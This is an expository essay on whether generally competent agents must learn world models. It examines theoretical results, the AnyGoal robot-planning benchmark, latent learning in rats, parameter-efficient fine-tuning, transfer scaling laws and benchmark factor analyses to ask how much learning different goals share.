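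The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if all states look the same to it. The goals still refer to the true states, and after its first action the agent can do no better than wander at random. It will keep ending up at the door and pushing it without knowing that it has done so. It only needs to know which bet to take. Cifuentes pointed out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. He added that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

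Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handled hidden states differently, by assuming that the environment can restart. An observer can then bring about the same situation repeatedly and question the agent each time. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

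### Competence in some places but not others

These theorems assume that the agent is about equally competent at a whole class of goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this assumption cannot hold at every depth for an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough to push such an agent past that rate. Small shortcomings can multiply over many steps. If an agent has 99% of the best possible chance at one step, and a goal requires that step 500 times in a row, it has less than 1% of the best possible chance overall. The last row of the earlier table is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that the failure rate stays at 99% at great depth.

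Lu and colleagues instead examined single transitions. If an agent does well at bets about one particular transition, the probability of that transition can be inferred from its choices, even if the agent does very badly elsewhere. In one example, at a depth of 100, their error bound was 0.67 percentage points, while the older formula gave 5.31. The improvement depends on a low failure rate, because part of their bound doesn't shrink with depth. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.2, the bound never falls below about 0.08.

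Their method also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to determine which transitions pass the test. It can therefore be used to check an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment, but not to learn how an unfamiliar one works. Lu and colleagues proved that behavior alone can be misleading when an agent performs badly. For example, waiting every morning for a bus that no longer runs would be sensible if it still ran, so an observer who assumed the person waiting was competent would infer the wrong timetable.

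In one of their experiments, an agent learned a patchy model of a 625-cell maze and planned its routes with a standard search algorithm. The researchers put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent took nearly the best route to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops when its goal was to write on the paper. This is unsurprising, since the researchers chose the locations by how accurate the model was there, but it shows how an agent with one world model and one planner can be good at one goal and bad at another that is no harder in itself.

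### The answer to Brooks

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot learn to generalise to long tasks without also learning a world model. The model-free approach was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid the difficulty of learning a model, but they argue that this difficulty is unavoidable.

The argument is strong against the idea that a general agent can do without information about how the world behaves. It is weaker against Brooks's claim that intelligence needs no *explicit* representations, because its definition of a world model counts information in any form, including information scattered throughout a policy. Brooks could accept the theorem and still build robots with nothing an engineer would recognise as a map.

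The goals in the proof mostly rule out the strategy Brooks favored, which is to act, look at the result and react, because the robot has to choose a light before it has pushed the door. If its goal were simply to get through the door, it could keep pushing until the door opened. Without deadlines, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach any state while knowing nothing about the odds. An agent needs that knowledge when it must commit itself in advance, or when its time or number of attempts is limited. Most important goals in the real world have such limits, so this point doesn't support Brooks's view in general, but it does suggest that some kinds of competence require much less of a model than others.

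### From shared information to equal efficiency

The argument for goal-independent competence starts from good predictions and concludes that an agent can pursue almost any goal about equally well. The theorem instead starts from competence at many goals and concludes that the agent has predictive information that those goals share. In terms of the formula C(*g*) = S + s(*g*), a general agent must incur a good part of S, but s(*g*) could still be small for one goal and enormous for another.

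An agent can also have the information in a world model without being able to use it. For example, an agent could consist of a gigantic table listing the right action for every bet about every transition. An observer could extract an accurate world model from its answers and give that model to a planner, but the agent itself has no planner and can't look up an action for a goal that isn't in the table. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent plans with its model. They argue that learning certain simple tasks gives an agent enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. Experiments on new goals are needed to find out how often trained agents do so in practice.

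Even an agent that plans with its model may need a great deal of computation to work out some plans. Richens and colleagues say that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder.

Sharing knowledge between goals is also easier than sharing it between environments. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Suppose the temperature of a room and the reading on its thermometer always change together. An agent can pursue any goal about them without knowing which one causes the other to change. But if somebody puts the thermometer in a bucket of ice, the agent needs to know that the reading doesn't control the room's temperature.

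Finally, competence at *one* goal isn't enough for the theorem to apply. The woman who drives to the grocery shop every Thursday has a policy that works, but an observer couldn't work out from that policy alone how likely the station road is to jam on a Sunday. An agent built for a single goal may keep only the information that its reward requires. A paperclip maximiser has a single final goal, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that it would have a general model of the world. It might need one anyway if making paperclips involved enough different subgoals, such as negotiating with suppliers, repairing machines and raising money. The theorem would then apply to its competence at those subgoals, provided they required it to weigh the probabilities of many different transitions.

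## How well do trained agents perform on goals they were not trained for?

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment in which three groups of rats ran a difficult maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. The third group found food every day, but only from day 11 on. Tolman and Honzik recorded each group's average number of wrong turns per day.

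The late-fed rats caught up with the always-fed rats overnight, after eating in the maze only once. The always-fed rats had by then eaten there eleven times. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure with a short commentary, shows the two groups level on day 12, and Ormrod (2008) adds in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* that the late-fed group even overtook the other. Many psychologists then believed that animals learn only when something rewards them. Ormrod explains that, if this were true, the late-fed rats would have started improving only after day 11, at the pace of the always-fed rats in their first few days.

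Tolman concluded that the late-fed rats had learned the maze during the ten days without food but had no reason to show it, and he called this *latent learning*. The rats that never found food also improved slightly, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. Leaving the maze may have been a small reward, in which case the first ten days were not entirely free of goals.

The experiment gives some support to the argument that competence carries over between goals, since the rats could use what they knew as soon as they had a reason to. It doesn't show that they had a map they could use to work out new routes. Tolman and two colleagues tested that in 1946 by training rats to take an indirect route to food, then blocking it and offering 18 other alleys. Ormrod reports that by far the most popular alley was one that seemed to lead straight to the food. But the meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst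 Maze 80 Years on* found that this result replicates poorly, and found little evidence that rats take such shortcuts.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which the type of preparation rats had made a significant difference to how they later learned to find food in a maze. One group explored the maze for five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty spot where food would later be. Other groups only got used to confinement or had no preparation. The paper models latent learning with *successor representations*, in which an animal stores, for each place, how often it can expect to be in every other place soon afterwards. These expectations depend on how the animal usually moves, so a rat that has walked to the same spot for five days will have different expectations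 from one that has wandered about.

### Storing predictions for later goals

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to build agents that can do what the late-fed rats did. Such an agent could learn a world model and plan from scratch for every new reward, or it could do much of the planning in advance.

In 2017 André Barreto and colleagues proposed a way to do this with *successor features*, which extend the successor representation from places to anything that a reward might depend on. Suppose a woman picks mushrooms in a wood full of ticks. The two features are the mushrooms she picks and the bites she gets. She usually takes the river path, but one summer she cared almost only about avoiding bites and learned the ridge path. She scores each trip by adding one point for each mushroom and subtracting some number of points for each bite.

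| Path | Mushrooms | Bites | Score if a bite costs 0.5 | Score if a bite costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ridge | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The expected numbers of mushrooms and bites are the successor features of each path. If she reads about Lyme disease and raises the cost of a bite from 0.5 to 1.5, she can switch to the ridge without walking either path again. In general, let *ψ*₁ and *ψ*₂ be the expected future totals of the two features if an agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy *π*. If the reward gives the features the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the expected total reward is

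Q(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁*ψ*₁(*s*, *a*) + *w*₂*ψ*₂(*s*, *a*)

The agent computes this for each stored policy and takes the action with the highest result. It repeats the comparison at every step, so it can switch between policies. If its estimates are accurate, it does at least as well as its best stored policy.

The method may still miss a better path. Suppose a third path, along a hedge, yields four mushrooms and one bite. If each bite subtracts 0.5 points, the hedge is worth 3.5 points and the river is better. For someone who cares far more about avoiding bites than finding mushrooms, the ridge is better. If each bite subtracts 1.5 points, the hedge is the best path, with 2.5 points. But the woman never had a goal that made the hedge worth learning, so she settles for the ridge and 2 points. Barreto and colleagues proved an upper bound on such losses, which grows with the distance between the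 new weights and the nearest weights that the agent has trained on. Their method also requires somebody to choose the features, so the woman's records of mushrooms and bites won't help her if she decides to look for orchids.

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier's *forward-backward representations*, from 2021, remove the need to choose features by hand. The agent learns a backward function *B*, which gives every state a short list of numbers, and a forward function *F*, which gives a list of the same length for every action in every state. *F* also depends on which policy the agent will follow afterwards, and each policy is labelled by another list of that length, *z*. Training adjusts the functions until the dot product of *F* and *B*(*s*), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, is roughly how often the agent will visit state *s*, relative to how common *s* is in the training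 data. The policy labelled *z* always takes the action for which the dot product of *F* and *z* is highest.

When a reward function *r* arrives, the agent computes one label from its data:

*z* = average of *r*(*s*) × *B*(*s*)

An action's expected total reward is the sum, over all states, of the reward in each state multiplied by how often the agent will visit it. Since *F* and *B* give the visits, this sum is the dot product of *F* and *z*. The policy labelled *z* maximises this dot product, so the agent can follow it without further planning. However, a short list of numbers cannot record every difference between states in a large world. The policy is therefore only approximately right, and its quality depends on which differences the agent has learned to record.

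In 2022, Touati, Jérémy Rapin and Ollivier published a comparison of agents on small simulated robots and mazes. Forward-backward agents reached about 85% of the performance of agents trained on the target reward, provided their training data came from good exploration. This early result falls short of the 95% that Yudkowsky suggested as a yardstick for equal efficiency, but the forward-backward agents had not practised the new task. It also suggests that agents can do a good deal of planning before they know the goal, as long as they have seen enough of the world.

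### Planning with video models

Other agents keep a world model and search for a plan when they are given a goal. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, they can learn from ordinary videos, which show how the world changes, and from recordings of robots, which also include the robots' actions.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of clips in an abstract code instead of pixels. It then trained a second predictor, which takes a robot arm's actions into account, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A person sets a goal by supplying a picture of the desired result. The system uses the second predictor to try out arm movements and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the picture, as measured in the abstract code.

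In two laboratories that were not in the training data, robot arms using V-JEPA 2 picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. Nobody had trained them on these tasks or given them a reward. But the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the object, so the planner didn't have to discover the order of the stages. The goals were also similar to what robot arms do in the training recordings, where they mostly move household objects. A goal that requires behavior unlike the behavior in the training data would be a harder test.

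### AnyGoal

In October 2026, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues published such a test, *AnyGoal*. They designed eight variants, with new goals, of four simulated tasks that researchers often use for world models. The physics is the same, and each position, angle and action in the variants is also common in the recordings of the original task, so only the combinations are unusual. A driver who has often braked on dry roads and often cruised in the rain would face the same difficulty the first time they had to brake in the rain.

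Nam and colleagues checked separately that each ingredient was familiar. For example, at least 95% of the values in a variant had to be no rarer than the rarest 1% in the original recordings. They then estimated how often the full combinations of situation and action occurred in those recordings, and chose goals for which many combinations were rare.

Nam and colleagues used models trained only on the original recordings, which show experts pursuing the original goal. Five of the models work from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict a compressed code, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three simpler models receive exact positions and angles from the simulator instead of images.

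All eight models use the same planner. It generates 300 random sequences of 25 actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. The agent then carries out the plan and may plan once more. The goal is always a situation that occurred 25 steps later in a recording, so each attempt covers only a short stretch of a task. The table gives average success rates for the five image models and for the three models with exact positions.

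| Task | What the agent has to do | Image models | Exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (original) | Go through a gap to a target in the other room | 91% | 100% |
| TR-Route | Follow a triangular route | 83% | 100% |
| Push-T (original) | Push a T-shaped block into a marked position | 58% | 91% |
| Avoid-T | Go to a corner without touching the block | 25% | 100% |
| Stack-T | Push the block over the mark, turned the other way | 28% | 64% |
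| Push-T Antigoal | Push the block away from the mark | 34% | 79% |
| Insert-Peg (original) | Put a peg into a slot | 40% | 72% |
| Avoid-Peg | Move the arm round the box without touching the peg | 49% | 87% |
| Extract-Peg | Pull the peg out and put it elsewhere | 14% | 20% |
| Cube (original) | Pick up a cube and move it to a target | 41% | 25% |
| Cube-Hop | Move the gripper about without moving the cube | 45% | 77% |
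| Cube-Diagonal | Hold the cube by opposite edges | 35% | 16% |

With exact positions, the models did as well or better on all four variants that involve only free movement, and worse on all four that involve handling an object. Nam and colleagues attribute this difference to how causes combine. In free space, an action moves the arm in much the same way wherever the arm is, so a model can apply what it has learned to a new combination. But when the gripper touches a peg, the effect of the same action depends on exactly how the gripper and peg meet.

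The drop from 72% to 20% on Extract-Peg is therefore probably partly due to poor transfer. But getting a peg out and carrying it away may also be harder than putting it in. Nam and colleagues didn't train any models on the variants for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from poor transfer.

Avoid-T is better evidence that some models transfer badly, because the models with exact positions succeeded almost every time. Their training recordings came from the same task, so those recordings evidently contained enough information about moving around the block. Yet LeWorldModel fell from 85% on Push-T to 27% on Avoid-T, DriftWorld from 43% to zero, and DINO-WM from 74% to 11%, even though DINO-WM uses a general-purpose vision system trained beforehand on other images. Objects in familiar positions can together form an unfamiliar image, which a model may encode incorrectly before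 it makes any prediction.

Sensorimotor World Model, also an image model, did not have this problem. It scored 85% on both Push-T and Avoid-T, and did at least as well on each of the four free-movement variants as on the original task. During training, it also learns to infer the robot's action from two successive images, which encourages it to keep track of whatever the robot can control. This extra exercise may explain the result, although Nam and colleagues didn't test that separately. It was not enough for handling objects, as the model's success rate was 24% on Extract-Peg, compared with 70% on Insert-Peg.

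A model can also predict less accurately and still be just as useful. Sensorimotor World Model's short-range prediction error was 84 times as large on Cube-Hop as on the original task, but its success rate rose from 73% to 75%. The planner only has to find one sequence of actions that works, and in free space there are many. On TR-Route, by contrast, LeWorldModel predicted slightly better over 25 steps than on TwoRoom but succeeded less often.

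### Learning the expert's habits

Nam and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to shortcuts that models learn from the behavior in their training data. In the Push-T recordings, an agent far from the block always moves towards it. A model can predict the next image from this habit without using the action it receives as input.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action, *π*(*s*), in a given state *s*, and let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the state that action *a* really leads to. Now consider a model that makes the prediction

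*T̂*(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*))

This model ignores *a* and always predicts the result of the expert's usual action. Its error on the training data is zero, because every recorded action is the expert's usual action. But a planner could not use it to choose among the 300 sequences, because it would predict the same result for all of them. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists sensitivity to interventions, which this model lacks, as one of four capabilities that distinguish a world model from a mere predictor.

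Real models are rarely so extreme, because real experts vary their actions a little. Nam and colleagues looked for a milder form of the shortcut in a model with LeWorldModel's architecture. They took states from the training data, replaced the expert's action in each state with others from a set of nine that covered the main directions of movement, and measured how much the model's internal activity changed. In all four environments, it changed less in regions where the original goal strongly constrained the expert's behavior. In the Cube task, for example, experts mostly move the gripper up or down near the table, and the model was less sensitive to sideways movements there.

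One would expect this if the model had partly learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions. But it is only a correlation, and low sensitivity is not always a mistake. For example, when a robot is pressed against a wall, pushing harder makes little difference. The results on Avoid-T also show that models trained on expert recordings don't always learn a harmful shortcut, since the models with exact positions learned from the same kind of behavior and could still plan around the block. Biased data make the shortcut possible, but whether a model learns it also seems to depend on its inputs and training objective.

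### The gap between an ideal model and a learned one

An agent with an ideal world model can keep all its probabilities when its goal changes, because they are right for every action, even those nobody has taken. But a learned model is reliable only where its data are informative, and in AnyGoal the old goal determined what data the model learned from. When the goal changes, the agent therefore has to consider actions whose outcomes it predicts poorly.

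In the theoretical results on reward-free exploration, the agent avoids this problem by exploring widely before it receives a goal. Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats also moved through the maze for ten days without food to draw them along one route. But wide exploration takes a lot of resources for a robot, and no robot can try every combination of situation and action. If a situation and an action together have ten components with ten possible values each, there are ten billion combinations.

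Nam and colleagues point out that a model may not need to see every combination. If the next value of each component depends on only three of the others, there are 1,000 relevant combinations per component, or at most 10,000 in total. They proved that if a model has learned these smaller rules accurately, it will also be accurate on new combinations, provided the inputs to each rule are familiar. The total error in one step also stays small, at most about 0.03 for ten components with an error of at most 0.01 each.

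The proof assumes that the model has found the right rules and can tell which apply, for example whether the gripper is touching the peg. Nam and colleagues don't claim that a model can learn this from expert recordings alone. A diagonal grip may also involve a kind of contact that isn't in any recording, so even the small rules would have unfamiliar inputs.

If an agent can act, it can try the new actions and correct its model, which AnyGoal didn't allow. This extra learning is part of the goal-specific cost *s*(*g*). It could be close to zero for Avoid-T, where some models needed no new data, but a robot that has only inserted pegs might need many attempts to learn to pull one out reliably.

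## What do pretrained models show about knowledge shared across tasks?

Most language models learn in two stages. During *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. It stores what it learns in its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During *fine-tuning*, developers train the network further on a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. One pretrained network can be the starting point for hundreds of tasks.

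Pretraining resembles the shared term S in the formula C(*g*) = S + s(*g*) because developers do it once, while fine-tuning resembles the goal-specific term s(*g*) because they repeat it for each task. The number of parameters that change and the number of examples a task requires give a rough estimate of s(*g*).

However, the resemblance is imperfect. If the pretraining text includes thousands of maths problems, the network will have learned some things that help only with maths. The developers have then already done part of the work specific to maths, and that work looks like part of S.

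### How small can the task-specific part be?

Suppose a sound engineer has a mixing desk with a thousand sliders. She wires them at random to five knobs, so that turning one knob moves all the sliders, each by its own fixed amount. If she can get nearly the sound she wants with the five knobs, she needed far fewer independent controls than the desk has.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar with the language models of the time, which had hundreds of millions of parameters. They kept the pretrained parameters *θ*₀ fixed and trained only a short list of numbers, *v*. A fixed random rule *P* turns this list into a change to the whole network:

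*θ* = *θ*₀ + *P*(*v*)

The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the length of the shortest list that works well enough, which Aghajanyan and colleagues defined as reaching 90% of the score that the network gets when every parameter can change. The table gives their estimates for MRPC and QQP. The task in MRPC is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP it is to judge whether two questions do. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP has about 363,000.

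| Pretrained model | Numbers needed for MRPC | Numbers needed for QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained their own RoBERTa-Base and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks during pretraining. It fell steadily for all six, although the pretraining data didn't include those tasks. One would expect this if pretraining builds knowledge that many tasks share. Harder tasks still consistently had higher intrinsic dimensions.

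The 90% threshold is lenient, though. If half the correct answers on a task are "yes" and ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, a short list has to reach only 76.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the short list would need to provide only 26.5 of the 35 points that fine-tuning adds, or about three quarters.

More recent models can manage with even smaller changes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, rewarding it for correct final answers to maths problems. Training adjusted only 13 numbers. At two bytes each, these take up 26 bytes, the same as the sentence "Show every step in detail."

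They report that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. But elsewhere in the paper, a table that takes its baselines from another study puts the untrained model at 88.2%, so the gain could be 15 points or only about 4. The same table shows clearer gains on harder tests:

| Test | Untrained | 13 numbers changed | 196 numbers changed | All parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
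| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Average of six tests | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

On average, changing 13 numbers gives about two thirds of the improvement that comes from changing all 7.6 billion, and changing 196 gives 87% of it.

### Selecting an ability or learning it

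Twenty-six bytes is too small to hold the contents of a maths course. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

The method makes this plausible. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, and a standard calculation splits each table into separate patterns, ordered by strength. In the main experiments, the trained numbers could only rescale and mix the two strongest patterns in each table. They could therefore strengthen or weaken what the network already did, but could add little that was new.

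The type of training also mattered. When the model learned by imitating written solutions instead of from rewards, changing 13 numbers raised its GSM8K score to only 83%. A written solution includes many irrelevant details, such as the choice of words, and nothing in the training data marks which details matter. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but that information is entirely about what the developers want.

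So a task can require a lot of knowledge even if a small update is enough to teach it to a model. A pianist who has spent weeks learning a waltz can play it when told only its name, but the name would be no use to her if she had never learned the piece. Similarly, a 13-number update is good evidence that the model had little left to learn, but it doesn't show how much of what it had already learned was specific to maths.

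Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. If so, Qwen's lower figure understates how much goal-specific training it needed, because some of that training happened during pretraining. The results are also limited to maths.

The number of parameters doesn't measure how much work it takes to find their values either. In the GSM8K experiments, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each problem on every pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts.

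### How much task data does pretraining replace?

Another approach is to ask how many examples of a task a pretrained network saves. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch, while others had first learned from 24 billion characters of ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues then worked out how much extra Python a network without pretraining would have needed to predict code equally well. They called this amount the *effective data transferred*, *D*ₜ, and when Python was scarce it closely followed the formula

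*D*ₜ = 19,000 × *D*^0.18 × *N*^0.38

where *D* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and *N* is the number of parameters in the network.

If someone fine-tunes a network with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python (several thousand lines), then according to the formula, pretraining is equivalent to training on about 140 million more characters, nearly 500 times the amount used for fine-tuning. The paper's graph suggests about 1,000 times for this case.

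This saves a huge amount of data for anyone who has little Python. But 24 billion characters of text replaced only 140 to 300 million characters of Python, so for this network alone, collecting the Python would have been far easier. If text and code take the same effort to collect per character, pretraining on text would save effort overall only after about 80 to 170 tasks like this one. Pretraining can therefore greatly reduce the data needed for each new task even if it isn't worthwhile for any single one.

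The savings grow with the size of the network, and one ten times as large gets about 2.4 times as much out of pretraining. But when there is ten times as much Python to train on, pretraining helps only about a seventh as much per character of Python. The savings also depend on what the pretraining data is about. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half the text with code in other programming languages, pretraining helped a network that had seen almost no Python about 11 times as much, and the network in the example above about four times as much. Even so, they concluded that training on Python itself was much better than training on other programming languages.

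Pretraining sometimes hurt performance. Given more than 100 million characters of Python, networks with only a million parameters did better when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*, because pretraining seemed to have set the parameters in ways that further training couldn't easily undo. They didn't investigate whether better training settings would prevent it, and large networks may behave differently. They also studied only one target task, so the formula's numbers may not apply to others.

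A later formula makes it easier to see what pretraining cannot replace. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), a network's error after *p* units of pretraining and *f* fine-tuning examples is

Error = (*G* + *A* × *p*^–*α*) × *f*^–*β* + *E*

where *α* and *β* are positive. As pretraining increases, the term with *A* shrinks towards zero, but *G* stays the same. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce the part of the error that *G* contributes, and *E* remains however much data there is. If *G* is small for every task, the argument for goal-independent competence is in good shape. If *G* is large for some tasks, no amount of general pretraining will give the network what it needs for them.

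### The common factor in benchmark scores

If competence is mostly general, models that are better at one task should also be better at others. Researchers can check this with *benchmarks*, standard tests that they give to many models.

Suppose 77 students each take eight exams. If the same students do well in every exam, a single number per student predicts most of the scores. *Principal component analysis* finds such numbers. It first finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between students, then the one that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

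*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports a principal component analysis of benchmark scores from 77 language models that had only been pretrained. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component, which is roughly an overall average, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component mainly reflected maths and programming, and the third mainly programming.

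*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a weaker common factor in newer and more varied benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variation in scores, and the second was only on the border of statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at *agentic* tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but comparatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic.

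Part of the difference between 80% and 50% probably comes from the choice of tests. Ruan and colleagues used mostly short text questions, which resemble each other more than computer tasks, video questions and research-level maths do. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that such studies have disagreed about whether language models have one underlying ability or several, and that these studies need tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities.

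Even a strong common factor has two possible explanations. Larger towns have more bakers and more dentists, but learning to bake doesn't make anyone a better dentist. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction between a "deep" world, in which one ability underlies many different tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which developers work on each ability separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The argument for goal-independent competence depends on something like the deep world, because in the contingent world a model's breadth comes from separate work on many specific goals.

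Some evidence points to the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at it but not exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on industry-specific training data. But developers might spend that money even if the training also helped with other tasks.

Models' size and age also make these results harder to interpret. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation, so it partly measures how big a model is. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding, the median was 0.68. But some benchmarks cover models released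 years apart, and almost any test would rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

Such correlations are also limited evidence about efficiency, because they compare models with one another, not tasks. Even if every benchmark ranked the models in the same order, one benchmark could still be far harder than another. The untrained Qwen model, for example, solved 88% of the problems in GSM8K but only 3% of those in AIME 2024, although both are maths tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch's index, allows for such differences by placing each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A common factor is therefore evidence that tasks share some of the learning they require, but it doesn't show that the further learning required is similar in amount from one goal to another.

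### When better predictions do not carry over

Progress on a popular benchmark doesn't always help with practical tasks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use both to pretrain image classifiers and to test them. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested pretrained models with ImageNet accuracy from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, with images from sources such as wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy weren't consistently better. The study shows that getting better at the original task may stop helping with others. It doesn't show that pretraining is useless, because all the models had some pretraining.

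An experiment with planets shows that a model can predict one thing almost perfectly and learn little that helps with a closely related task. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

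In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which should have taken only a few examples if it had learned to represent masses and distances.

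Vafa and colleagues took the network's force predictions on five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample's predictions. The five formulas were all different, and three of them didn't include distance at all. The test was not too hard, because a very simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

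Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks nearly always chose legal moves, but one that was fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. It seemed to have learned roughly what it needed to predict the next move.

Pretraining can make new tasks much easier for a network to learn, even if it doesn't give the network a complete model of the world. One new task was to identify which player had more tiles in a game of Othello. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, got 75% right when it learned this task from scratch, but 96% after pretraining on Othello moves. Pretraining also helped four other types of network on this task and two similar ones.

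Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 slices and given each slice an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which slices were adjacent, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary coordinates instead. They also added small errors to the training data, so the network learned to cope with its own mistakes.

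With these changes, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it could see. When it could see 100, its internal activity closely matched the dimensions of an ellipse. When it could see only two, its activity matched the force almost perfectly. The reason is clear from the approximate equation for a planet's next position:

next position ≈ 2 × current position – previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

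The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, to predict how the path will bend. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the path along it.

The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because small errors in individual positions mattered less. So the best approach for predicting orbits isn't the easiest to carry over to predicting forces. Training a network to do as well as possible at one task can make its knowledge less reusable for other tasks.

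These results don't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem in which the sun always has the same mass. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its star is, so a network given only two positions couldn't accurately predict the orbits in that experiment. Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could read the force from the network's activity, not whether the network could quickly learn to predict forces.

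Video models are a more encouraging example. According to *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), a video model called Wan, after training only on computer-generated lamps, made a lamp in a real photograph swing as the laws of motion require, although nobody had built those laws into its training. But the experiments also showed that a model can reproduce a law and still fail to work out an object's state from a single picture, or to carry that state from one stretch of video to the next. This fits the AnyGoal results, where the same model could succeed at one goal and fail at another that depended on the same physics.

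### Is a new task a new goal?

These experiments mostly measure how much skill carries over between tasks. A network that labels film reviews shows no sign of having goals about films, and fine-tuning it to label restaurant reviews wouldn't obviously give it a new final goal. Skill transfer is still relevant to the claim that efficiency varies little between goals, since an agent needs skills whatever its goal is. But nearly all the tasks above end with a single answer, while a real-world goal may require thousands of different steps.

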